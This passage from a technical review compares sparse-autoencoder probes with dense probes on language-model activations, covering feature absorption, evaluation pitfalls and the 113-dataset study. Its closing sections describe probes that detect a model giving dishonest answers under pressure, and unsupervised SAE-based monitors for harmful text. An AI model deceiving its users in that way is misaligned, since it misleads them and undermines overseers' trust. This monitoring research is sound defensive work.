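Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that a few latents carry the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A is for Absorption* by predicting the first letter of a token, a task with unambiguous labels. They trained a dense probe for each of the 26 letters on activations from Gemma 2 2B, then found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. They scored the probes and latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of positives that are caught). No SAE's latents matched the dense probes' average F1.

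One cause is feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace one general latent. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the model's first layer, one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Giving a probe both latents instead of one raised its F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Splitting a concept in two does little harm because a probe that uses both latents (k = 2) can recover it. Makelov and colleagues found a worse form, in which SAEs split a binary concept across many latents with no clear meaning.

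Absorption is harder to repair. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to detect tokens starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its dictionary direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so the two latents contributed similar amounts of that direction.

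To check whether the language model used this component, Chanin and colleagues switched off latents one at a time while the model named the first letter. They added the reconstruction error back so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the model's output. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

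Absorption happens because it lowers the SAE's training loss. Suppose a parent concept, such as "starts with S", has direction f₁, and a child concept, such as "short", has direction f₂. The directions are perpendicular with length 1, and the child never appears without the parent. Chanin and colleagues compared these two SAEs, both of which reconstruct every input perfectly:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
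|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction of the parent latent | f₁ | f₁ − f₂ |
| Dictionary direction of the child latent | f₂ | f₂ + f₁ |
| Code for the parent alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for parent and child together | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the parent appears alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 with it. Dictionary directions are usually held at length 1, which makes the last code (0, 1.41) and the average with absorption about 0.27, still below 0.30. Absorption also reduces L0, because it replaces two active latents with one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too, and in every SAE they tested across three model families.

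Absorption does not affect a dense probe with weights f₁, which scores 1 whether or not the child is present. A probe on the parent latent alone misses every input that contains the child. Adding the child latent fixes this, but if the latents for ten different words have absorbed "starts with S", the probe needs ten more latents. This weakens the case for SAE probes when labels are scarce, because each of these latents fires on only one word and its variants, and the training set may contain no example from which the probe could learn to use it.

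A wider dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Width adds little to the number of labels needed under Ng's bound, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, and more absorption means more relevant latents. The first-letter task may overstate the difficulty, since every word starts with exactly one letter and so always implies that letter. Relationships with exceptions still cause milder absorption. In an artificial model where the child feature appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent's value fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was also present.

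### Missed firings and shrinkage

Latents also fail to fire for simpler reasons. A JumpReLU threshold that removes false positives can also remove weak true signals, and a TopK encoder drops a latent when enough others have larger values. In the first-letter task, latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and those from SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare ones such as "z" did best at the lowest L0. Someone who uses a single downloaded SAE for many tasks therefore can't choose an L0 that suits them all.

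The cost to a probe is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a probe uses one latent, which never fires on negatives and fires on a share R of positives. A positive on which it fires beats every negative, and a positive on which it doesn't fire ties with every negative. The AUC is therefore

R + (1 − R)/2 = (1 + R)/2

A latent that fires on 80% of positives and no negatives has an AUC of 0.9. It would have to fire on 90% of positives to match a dense probe with an AUC of 0.95.

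Shrinkage harms a probe less than its effect on reconstruction suggests. If an L1 penalty lowers every value of a latent by 1, then 3, 2 and 0.5 become 2, 1 and 0. The difference between the two larger values is unchanged, so a probe can compensate by changing its constant, and only the weak signal is lost. Shrinkage also moves part of a dense probe's score into the error term. If a concept's true value is 3 and its reconstructed value is 2, a third of its contribution ends up in the error. This is another reason not to treat the share of a score in the error term as the share of information lost. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, including Gemma Scope, largely avoid shrinkage because their training doesn't penalise the size of the latents.

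### Adding the error back

A defender of SAE probes can reply that the probe should also receive the reconstruction error, which has d entries, for a total of W + d inputs. Since a = Dz + b_D + e, a probe with weights Dᵀw on the latents and w on the error reproduces w·a apart from a constant. The larger probe can therefore express both any dense probe and any SAE probe, so the information argument no longer applies to it.

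A probe given the SAE latents and the error e may still be unable to learn the dense solution w. Suppose w has length 1 and the SAE has 131,072 random dictionary directions in 3,584 dimensions. The average absolute overlap between w and a dictionary direction is about 0.013, so the absolute values of the latents' weights, Dᵀw, sum to about 1,750. A probe on a single latent could have a sum of 1, and an L1 penalty would strongly favour it. Supplying the activation a in place of the error avoids this problem. The information is the same, since e = a − â and the latents determine the reconstruction â, but the probe can put the weights w directly on a and leave the latents' weights at zero.

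The penalty on the d dense weights determines how much of the sparse prior remains. If the penalty is very heavy, the result is an ordinary SAE probe, which can't recover the signal the SAE lost. If it is very light, the result is a dense probe with extra inputs, which needs at least about as many labels as a dense probe alone. Between these extremes, the probe uses latents where possible and the dense weights for what the latents miss. This could save labels if the latents carry most of the concept. If most of the usable signal is in the SAE's reconstruction error, the probe has to learn the concept mainly through the dense weights, and the prior helps little.

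Choosing the right penalty takes held-out labels, which are scarce when the prior is supposed to help. The combined probe is also harder to interpret, because part of its score comes from a dense direction with no latents to describe it. Its success would support only the weaker claim that SAE latents are a useful addition to the raw activation, even if they are a poor replacement for it.

### Google DeepMind's decision on SAE research

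In March 2025, Smith and colleagues, whose team had released Gemma Scope, announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. They had looked for a practical task where SAEs might have an edge and chosen detecting harmful requests, but dense probes did better. They wrote that this result was disheartening but would not have been enough by itself to change their priorities.

Smith and colleagues argued more broadly that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat simpler methods shouldn't be so hard to find. Other researchers had reported negative results for SAEs in probing, in unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject) and in steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations). The few successes against proper baselines were mostly in niche or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues also cited known defects such as absorption, and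 doubted that all of them could be fixed. The probing evidence wasn't entirely independent of their work, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the announcement and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

The team kept using SAEs to explore models and debug datasets, and did not claim to know why the probes had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help a sparse probe. Or the necessary concepts might exist in the model but be missing from the SAEs or badly represented by them, in which case better SAE training could help. The results support using dense probes today, but they don't show whether raw activations are enough or current dictionaries are poor.

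The decision still stood at the end of 2025. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded that July. The team's December essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, was more critical of its earlier SAE work. In it, the team admitted "significant tactical errors", chiefly spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction instead of measuring progress on practical tasks.

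The same team nevertheless trained Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is a lower priority and offers the suite as a tool for other researchers. Partly to reduce absorption, the team used a Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one to reconstruct the activation on their own. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they trained the suite in response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models produce complex behaviour. The researchers doing that work were trying to explain models, so their interest in SAEs is no reason to expect better classifiers.

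## How to compare the two kinds of probe fairly

Much of the evidence against SAE probes comes from a 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which appeared at ICML in 2025. The outcome of any such comparison can depend on choices that have little to do with whether sparsity helps, such as which layer to probe, how to pick the latents and how to decide which probe did better.

### The design of the 113-dataset study

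Each dataset consists of texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others should be hard for any probe, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, or whether one sentence logically implies another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the researchers cut the beginning off any that were longer. In the standard setting, a probe is trained on 1,024 labelled examples, or on as many as the dataset has if fewer are available. Test sets have at least 100 examples, and 1,945 on average.

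Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, probing the last token's activation at layer 20. They repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16, using a TopK SAE with a width of about 128,000 and an L0 of 55.

They trained five baseline methods on the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression without a penalty on the leading principal components
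- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

Each method had ten hyperparameter settings, which for logistic regression were penalty strengths between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. The SAE probes used only logistic regression. Three of the baselines were nonlinear, so the SAE probes were compared with more than dense linear probes. This probably made little difference, because logistic regression was most often the best baseline.

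The choice of layer may matter more. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average, and they tested SAE probes at only one layer per model. A reader objected to this in the discussion below Subhash and Josh's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper. A model might represent a concept with a few latents at one layer but not at layer 20. A dense probe at layer 20 could still do fairly well by combining many weakly related directions, but a probe limited to k latents could not. The reader suggested giving every method a choice of layers. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted it would make a big difference.

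### Selecting the latents

For each SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues kept the k latents with the largest differences between class means in the training data. For latent i, the difference is

dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over the positives − mean of zᵢ over the negatives|

The absolute value matters because a latent that fires mainly on negatives is also useful, as the probe can give it a negative weight.

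The table applies the rule to three made-up latents and a training set of eight texts:

| Latent | Values on the positives | Values on the negatives | dᵢ | AUC of the latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 30, 0, 20, 0 | 0, 28, 0, 10 | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 0.84 (negative weight) |

The rule ranks B first only because its values are large, though B is barely better than guessing. A separates the classes perfectly but is ranked last. With k = 1 the probe uses only B, and with k = 2 it still leaves out A.

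In this example, dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation over all eight texts ranks the latents correctly, with scores of 1.95 for A, 1.34 for C and 0.24 for B.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness but keep the unscaled rule for their own SAE probes, which use 1,024 latents. They say Kantamneni and colleagues found scaling helpful for k below 32 and unnecessary above it. The ranking matters less when k is large, because a useful latent only has to be among the top k. The unscaled rule is therefore most likely to have hurt the k = 16 probes.

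*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a selection rule that ignores scale. It ranks latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires. In the example, A scores 1 bit, C scores 0.19, and B, which fires on half of each class, scores 0. The drawback is that a latent that fires on every text, but more strongly on positives, would also score 0.

Scale affects the L1 penalty too. To add 3 to the probe's score, a latent with a value of 1 needs a weight of 3, while a latent with a value of 30 needs a weight of only 0.1. The first weight incurs thirty times the penalty. Standardising the latents, so that each has the same variance, removes this difference. *Massive Activations* standardises and selects latents using only the training data in each cross-validation fold. Otherwise the held-out labels would influence which latents are selected,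 and the validation score would be too high.

### The effects of k, width and L0

Before the main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes with all the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20, for k from 1 to 512, and averaged the test AUCs over all the datasets.

Probe AUC rose with k on almost every dataset, usually smoothly, though on some it jumped at a particular value of k. One would expect a smooth rise if SAEs spread a concept over many latents, as work on splitting and absorption suggests.

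SAE width made little difference, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better when averaged over the other choices. This does not support the idea that a wider dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for the concept being probed.

A higher L0 gave better probes. A finding by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, may explain why. They found that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which leads an SAE to mix correlated concepts in its latents to improve reconstruction. Too high an L0 also mixes concepts, so the benefit of raising it should eventually end. In the language-model SAEs they tested, the L0 that their method identified as correct coincided with the best sparse-probing performance.

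The effects of width and L0 are easy to confuse when comparing published SAEs. On a spam-detection task, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that an SAE with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408. Either the greater width or the lower L0 could explain the worse result.

For the main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAE with the highest L0 at widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million. With each SAE, they used k = 16 for a probe that is easy to interpret and might overfit less, and k = 128 for performance, which gave six SAE probes. Since AUC was still rising beyond k = 128, a larger k would probably have made the SAE probes slightly stronger when labels were plentiful.

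They chose k and the SAEs using test scores, which they acknowledge slightly leaks test data. The leak favours the SAE probes, but probably not by much, because they based these choices on averages over many datasets instead of the best score on each one.

### Why choosing by test score misleads

A probe's measured AUC is its true AUC plus sampling error, because the test set is finite. The probe with the highest measured AUC out of several therefore tends to have a positive error.

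Suppose ten probes all have a true AUC of 0.85, and their measured scores have independent, roughly normal errors with a standard error of 0.02. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The best probe will therefore appear to score about

0.85 + 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88

even though it is no better than the others. If a researcher tries ten SAEs, reports the best and compares it with a single dense probe whose true AUC is also 0.85, the SAE probe will appear to lead by 0.03.

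A standard error of 0.02 corresponds to a test set of about 400 examples, half of them positive. With 100 examples, the size of the smallest test sets in the study, the standard error is about 0.04 and the best of the ten would appear to score about 0.91. Real probes tested on the same texts tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the errors of every pair of probes had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be half as large.

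### The quiver of arrows

To avoid this problem, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits instead of two probes. They call the method the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a probing method. For each dataset it works as follows:

1. Train each baseline method with all its hyperparameter settings, and keep the setting with the highest AUC on validation data, which the probe did not train on.
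2. Choose the baseline method with the highest validation AUC.
3. Record that method's AUC on the test data.
4. Add the SAE probes to the set of methods and repeat steps 1 to 3.
5. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The result measures the gain from having SAE probes available. The test data are not used to choose the method, so the choice does not inflate the test score. In the example with ten identical probes, the winner's validation score would still average 0.88, but its test score would average 0.85.

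The gain can be negative. Suppose the scores on one dataset are:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours on activations | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SAE probe, k = 16 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe, k = 128 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Without SAE probes, the researcher chooses logistic regression and gets a test AUC of 0.90. When SAE probes are also available, the researcher chooses the k = 128 probe and gets 0.89, so the gain from adding them is −0.01. Extra options can lower the test AUC only because the researcher has to choose a probe without seeing the test scores.

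Kantamneni and colleagues note that including several SAE probes may put SAEs at a disadvantage, since each extra probe is another chance for a lucky validation score. They also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still performed worse.

The method needs enough validation data to distinguish the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues held out a fifth of the examples when they had more than 128, and used cross-validation for smaller sets. With three or fewer, they had to choose by training score. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation AUC and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so the fact that SAE probes were chosen most of the time is not evidence of their quality. The gain at those sizes is close to what a direct comparison between one SAE probe and the chosen baseline would give.

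### When validation data do not represent test data

Choosing by validation score works only if a method that does well on the validation data also tends to do well on the test data. Wrong labels weaken this link. If someone flips a random fraction f of the labels in a balanced validation set, a probe with a true AUC of A has an expected validation AUC of

0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5)

With 30% of labels flipped, probes with true AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 have expected validation scores of 0.64 and 0.62, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. If the validation set is a fifth of 1,024 examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and choosing between the probes by validation score is largely luck. With half the labels flipped, every probe has an expected score of 0.5 and the choice is entirely luck.

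The ranking of the methods can reverse when the test texts differ in kind from the validation texts. For example, a probe that relies on an English phrase may have the best validation score on English texts and the worst test score on French ones. More English validation data would reduce the noise in the validation scores, but it would also make this probe more likely to be chosen.

For both situations, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression on activations with one SAE probe chosen in advance, instead of using the quiver. For wrong labels, this was the k = 128 probe on the SAE with 16,000 latents. For changed texts, they used an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, because descriptions of its latents were already available. That choice is reasonable for explaining failures, but SAEs with a higher L0 generally gave better probes, so the comparison may understate what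 SAE probes can do.

### Mean AUC, win rate and gain over a toolkit

Researchers can summarise the results over many datasets in at least three ways, and the summaries can disagree. Suppose that on ten datasets an SAE probe beats the baseline by 0.005 on seven and loses by 0.05 on three:

- The win rate, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe scores higher, is 70%.
- The difference in mean AUC is −0.0115, because the few losses are large.
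- The gain over a toolkit is +0.0035 if the user always picks the better probe, and about −0.006 if the user picks at random.

A win rate also depends on how many methods are compared. Six equally good methods with independent errors and no ties would each win on about 17% of datasets, while two would each win on 50%.

The gain from adding SAE probes to a toolkit of baseline probes matters most to someone deciding whether to use them. It is weaker evidence about whether a sparse basis is a useful prior. If an SAE probe matched the best baseline on every dataset, it would add nothing to the toolkit, but it would show that each concept can be predicted from a few latents.

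Averaging over 113 datasets makes small differences easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same Gemma 2 2B SAE five times with different random seeds. For probes with k = 5 on these datasets, the standard deviation of the mean accuracy was 0.002, and a difference between two single runs had to be about 0.008 to be unlikely to be noise. On an older benchmark with five datasets, the required difference at k = 5 was 0.012. At k = 1, it was 0.035 on the older benchmark and 0.004 on the larger one.

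Chanin judged the 113-dataset benchmark the most reliable of those he tested, but it still did not rank similar SAEs consistently. When he trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each, every seed gave a different best variant at k = 16. Confirming a small lead for one SAE over another therefore takes more than one training run.

### How an early positive result became negative

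The paper replaced an early post from a two-week research sprint. In that post, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across more than 60 datasets, and in 35% of the comparisons with fewer than 34 training examples. According to the post, SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

Those win rates were weak evidence of an advantage. The post compared SAE probes with whichever of five baselines had the highest test score. An SAE probe that was only as good as the baselines would win 17% to 50% of such comparisons, depending on how many of the baselines were competitive and how similar their errors were. Choosing the baseline by test score made the baselines look stronger than they were, but the authors also chose their SAE partly because it won most often on the test data.

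Subhash and Josh report that the favourable results for SAE probes disappeared as they improved the comparison. SAE probes had seemed to beat the baseline on some very noisy datasets. But when they chose between the two by validation AUC instead of test AUC, they couldn't reliably pick the better one. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

SAE probes lost other apparent advantages when the authors used stronger baselines. SAE latents had exposed misleading patterns in some datasets, and an ordinary logistic regression probe turned out to expose such patterns too. The authors had thought only SAE probes could do this, until Neel Nanda suggested running the logistic regression probe over a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. SAE probes that used every token also looked less promising once the authors gave the dense probes a better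 way to combine tokens.

The authors say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" and had wanted SAEs to do better. Their experience shows what to check before believing a favourable result for SAE probes, though it doesn't prove that every such result has the same flaw.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Tune both probes equally. Each should have a similar number of settings to choose from and the same validation data. Using the same penalty strength for both isn't enough, because latents and activations have different scales. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the settings in advance because they had as few as one positive example and couldn't spare any for validation. This is realistic, but the result then depends partly on how well the fixed settings suit each probe.

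- Pool tokens equally well. If the SAE probe can use the whole text, the dense probe should be able to as well, with a pooling method that suits raw activations. Applying the same formula to both may not be fair, since taking the maximum of each coordinate makes more sense for latents than for activations.

- Count all the labels. The examples used to select latents, k, the SAE and the layer are part of the SAE probe's label budget, and the dense probe should have the same number. Unlabelled text matters too. An SAE learns from billions of unlabelled activations, while the principal-component baseline in the 113-dataset study could use no more components than it had training examples. A baseline whose components came from a large unlabelled collection would be a closer match.

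- Count the cost of the SAE. Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 30 million latents in total for Gemma Scope, and many models have no such suite to download. Tyagi and Heimersheim found no public SAEs for the Qwen3 models they studied and used a related kind of sparse network, called a transcoder, for most of them. For the 32-billion-parameter model they found neither.

The amount of computation an SAE probe needs depends on the SAE's design. Computing all 131,072 latents from an activation of 3,584 numbers takes about 470 million multiplications per token, compared with 3,584 for a dense probe. With a JumpReLU SAE, the probe needs to compute only the k latents it uses, which takes about 57,000 multiplications for k = 16. A TopK SAE has to compute all the latents to find the largest.

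The *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package based on the 113-dataset study, makes several of these conditions easier to meet. It runs baselines and SAE probes on the same tasks, can load SAEs from many sources, and covers plentiful, scarce and unbalanced data. The user still has to choose the layer and account for the compute used to train the SAE.

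## Results with plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

If a sparse basis is a useful prior, SAE probes should improve relative to dense probes as labels become fewer or less reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets, first with plentiful, balanced labels and then with scarce, unbalanced or wrong ones. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of the four conditions. Two other studies cover more extreme cases, one with a handful of positive examples among many negatives and one with no positive examples.

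### Plentiful labels

With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the set of baseline methods slightly lowered the mean test AUC.

The mean change over all 113 datasets understates the loss on those 14. On the other 99, the researcher uses the same baseline whether or not SAE probes are available, so the change is zero. The average change on the 14 is therefore about eight times the overall mean.

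An appendix to the study lists test scores for 46 of the datasets, which allows a direct comparison between logistic regression on the last token's activation and a k = 128 probe on an SAE with an L0 of 408. The dense probe scored higher on 36 datasets, the SAE probe scored higher on one, and they tied to three decimal places on nine. The mean gap was about 0.015. These are some of the scores:

| Task | Dense probe | SAE probe | Difference |
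|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same thing? | 0.891 | 0.823 | −0.068 |
| Is a medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.563 | −0.055 |
| Is a post hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | −0.048 |
| Was a historical figure a politician? | 0.750 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Is a message spam? | 0.999 | 0.998 | −0.001 |
| Does a text contain "living room"? | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Is a commonsense statement true? | 0.695 | 0.708 | +0.013 |

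Easy datasets make the average gap between the two probes look smaller. On 18 of the 46 datasets, both probes scored at least 0.99, so neither could have scored much higher than the other. On the other 28, the mean gap was about 0.025.

The one win, on commonsense statements, is weak evidence of an advantage. If that test set is about as large as the study's average of 1,945 examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.012, so a lead of 0.013 could easily be due to chance. A k = 128 probe on a sparser SAE, with an L0 of 68, scored 0.689 on the same task, below the dense probe.

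### Few training examples

Kantamneni and colleagues next trained the probes with 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples, and kept the test sets unchanged. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any size. This is the most direct evidence against the statistical argument for SAE probes, which predicts the largest gain when labels are scarce.

The results for the smallest training sets mostly concern a single SAE probe, because the tie-breaking rule favoured SAE probes, then the narrowest SAE, then the largest k. In a tie, this rule selected the k = 128 probe on the SAE with 16,000 latents. The k = 16 probes, which have fewer weights to fit, could be selected only with a strictly better validation score. The negative result doesn't depend entirely on this rule, since SAE probes also had a lower mean AUC than logistic regression in every regime.

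One possible explanation is that the prior helps only in a narrow range of training sizes, even for a concept with a strong latent. A dense probe may also learn such a concept easily from the 25 or so examples needed to select the latent.

The averages could hide gains on individual datasets, and Kantamneni and colleagues found some on which SAE probes did better. But a practitioner would have to identify those datasets from validation scores, which is hardest when there are few labels to validate on.

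### Unbalanced classes

In the class imbalance experiments, the share of positives in the training data ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, and each test set had the same share as its training set. Again, SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any share. They were the best probes on validation data more often when the classes were very unbalanced.

Across the three regimes with poor labels, the number of datasets on which an SAE probe came out ahead in this way reached as many as 40. This seems hard to square with an average gain of zero, but validation scores are noisy. The average gain is

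(1/113) × the sum of (SAE probe's test AUC − replaced baseline's test AUC)

where the sum covers only the datasets on which an SAE probe had the best validation score. Nothing in this formula requires the differences to be positive.

Suppose the best SAE probe has a true AUC 0.015 below the best baseline on every dataset, and the difference between their validation scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The SAE probe then has the higher validation score whenever the error is more than half a standard deviation in its favour, which happens 31% of the time. A researcher who picks the probe with the higher validation score would choose SAE probes on about 35 of the 113 datasets and lose 0.015 on each, which would lower the overall mean by about 0.005. If the two probes were equally good, the researcher would choose SAE probes on about 56 datasets and gain nothing.

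Noise may also explain why SAE probes did well on validation data at extreme imbalances. If 5% of 1,024 examples are positive and a fifth of the examples are held out for validation, the validation set contains only about ten positives. For a probe with a true AUC of 0.85, the measured AUC then has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with about 0.03 for a balanced validation set of the same size. This extra noise makes a slightly worse probe more likely to get the highest validation AUC.

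### Wrong labels

To test robustness to wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped 0% to 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The SAE probe had a higher test AUC than logistic regression in many individual cases, and the noise level had little effect on how often. On average, though, the SAE probe did not beat logistic regression, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

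This is evidence against the idea that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents will ignore wrong labels. One problem is that the wrong labels also affect which latents the probe receives. Flipping a fraction f of the labels in a balanced dataset mixes the two classes, so the expected difference between a latent's class means falls from Δ to

(1 − 2f)Δ

The number of examples needed to rank a relevant latent above the irrelevant ones is proportional to the inverse square of this difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)². At f = 0.3 this factor is 6.25. By the rough estimate given earlier, a strong latent then needs about 156 examples instead of 25, and a weak one needs 2,500 instead of 400, which is more than the 1,024 examples in the largest training sets.

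A dense probe has no selection step, but a stronger L2 penalty can also stop it from fitting individual wrong labels. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about the concept, so neither probe can learn it.

Kantamneni and colleagues had in mind data in which some users answer at random. Half of the random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right by chance, so flipping 30% of the labels corresponds to 60% of users answering at random. The experiment is less informative about systematic mistakes, such as annotators repeatedly mislabelling the same kind of sentence, which both probes could learn as if they were part of the concept.

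### The same tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated all four tests on Llama 3.1 8B. SAE probes again failed to improve on the baselines with plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or wrong labels. But with plentiful labels, SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma 2 9B.

This replication used a TopK SAE on Llama, so the negative result is less likely to be specific to Gemma or to JumpReLU SAEs. It is a weaker test of how well SAE probes can perform, because it used only one SAE, which had a low L0.

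### A handful of positives among many negatives

The lowest positive share in the 113-dataset study was 5%, but someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have one example of it and thousands of examples of normal behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation in a paper for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. They used two tasks:

- Spam detection: probes on Gemma 2 9B classified emails, with 1,750 negative examples for training.
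- Honesty detection: probes on Llama 3.3 70B detected dishonest answers, with 340 negative examples. The model first answered a question correctly under neutral conditions and then faced pressure to give a false answer, so a wrong answer couldn't be due to ignorance.

For each task, they compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, using balanced test sets. The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

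| Positive examples | Spam, AUC | Spam, recall | Honesty, AUC | Honesty, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

A simple calculation suggests why extra negatives help and why the benefit has a limit. If a latent or an activation coordinate has the same standard deviation σ in both classes, the difference between its class means has a standard error of

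σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. With equal numbers this is σ√(2/n₁). With unlimited negatives it falls to σ√(1/n₁), which is what a balanced training set with twice as many positives would give. Extra negatives are therefore worth at most a doubling of the positives for this purpose, and doubling matters more when there are three positives than when there are 100.

The calculation applies equally to latents and to activation coordinates, so it gives no reason to expect the extra negatives to favour SAE probes. The table doesn't show whether they do, because it averages the gains for the best five probes of any kind. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested 13 kinds: four dense linear probes, four SAE probes, four that compare a text with the average positive and negative, and one attention probe.

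Their SAE probes used k = 1,024, so they also relied less on sparsity than those in the 113-dataset study. The SAE for the spam task has an L0 of 408, so a single positive example has only about 400 non-zero latents at its last token. The selection step can keep most of these and hundreds of others, so narrowing them to the few that matter depends on the L1 penalty. A probe with k = 16 would test the sparse prior more directly, although with one positive example it could easily pick the wrong latents.

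Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam emails to use as positive examples. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised AUC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails. When labels are scarce, it makes sense to compare an SAE with simple remedies like these, as well as with a dense probe on the original examples.

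### Detecting harmful text without harmful examples

A monitor may have no examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, treated this as anomaly detection, in which a detector learns what safe text looks like and flags whatever is unusual. For each of six language models, they collected about 206,000 activations from the ends of safe responses and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on them. They then tested how well the detectors separated safe text from harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks.

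Their simplest detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Encode the safe texts with the SAE and group the codes into clusters.
2. Keep only the latents that fire on the largest number of safe texts.
3. For a new text, find the cluster with the nearest average code.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the text's code and that average over the kept latents. A large total marks the text as unusual.

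A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, adapts the SAE to each cluster and scores each text by its reconstruction error. Texts that the SAE reconstructs badly count as unusual.

These are the mean AUCs for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

| Detector | Input | Harmful examples in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | activations | no | 0.692 |
| CVDD | SAE latents | no | 0.806 |
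| Mahalanobis distance | activations | no | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | activations | no | 0.903 |
| FreqMask-KM | SAE latents | no | 0.904 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | adapted SAE | no | 0.909 |
| Linear probe | activations | yes | 0.986 |

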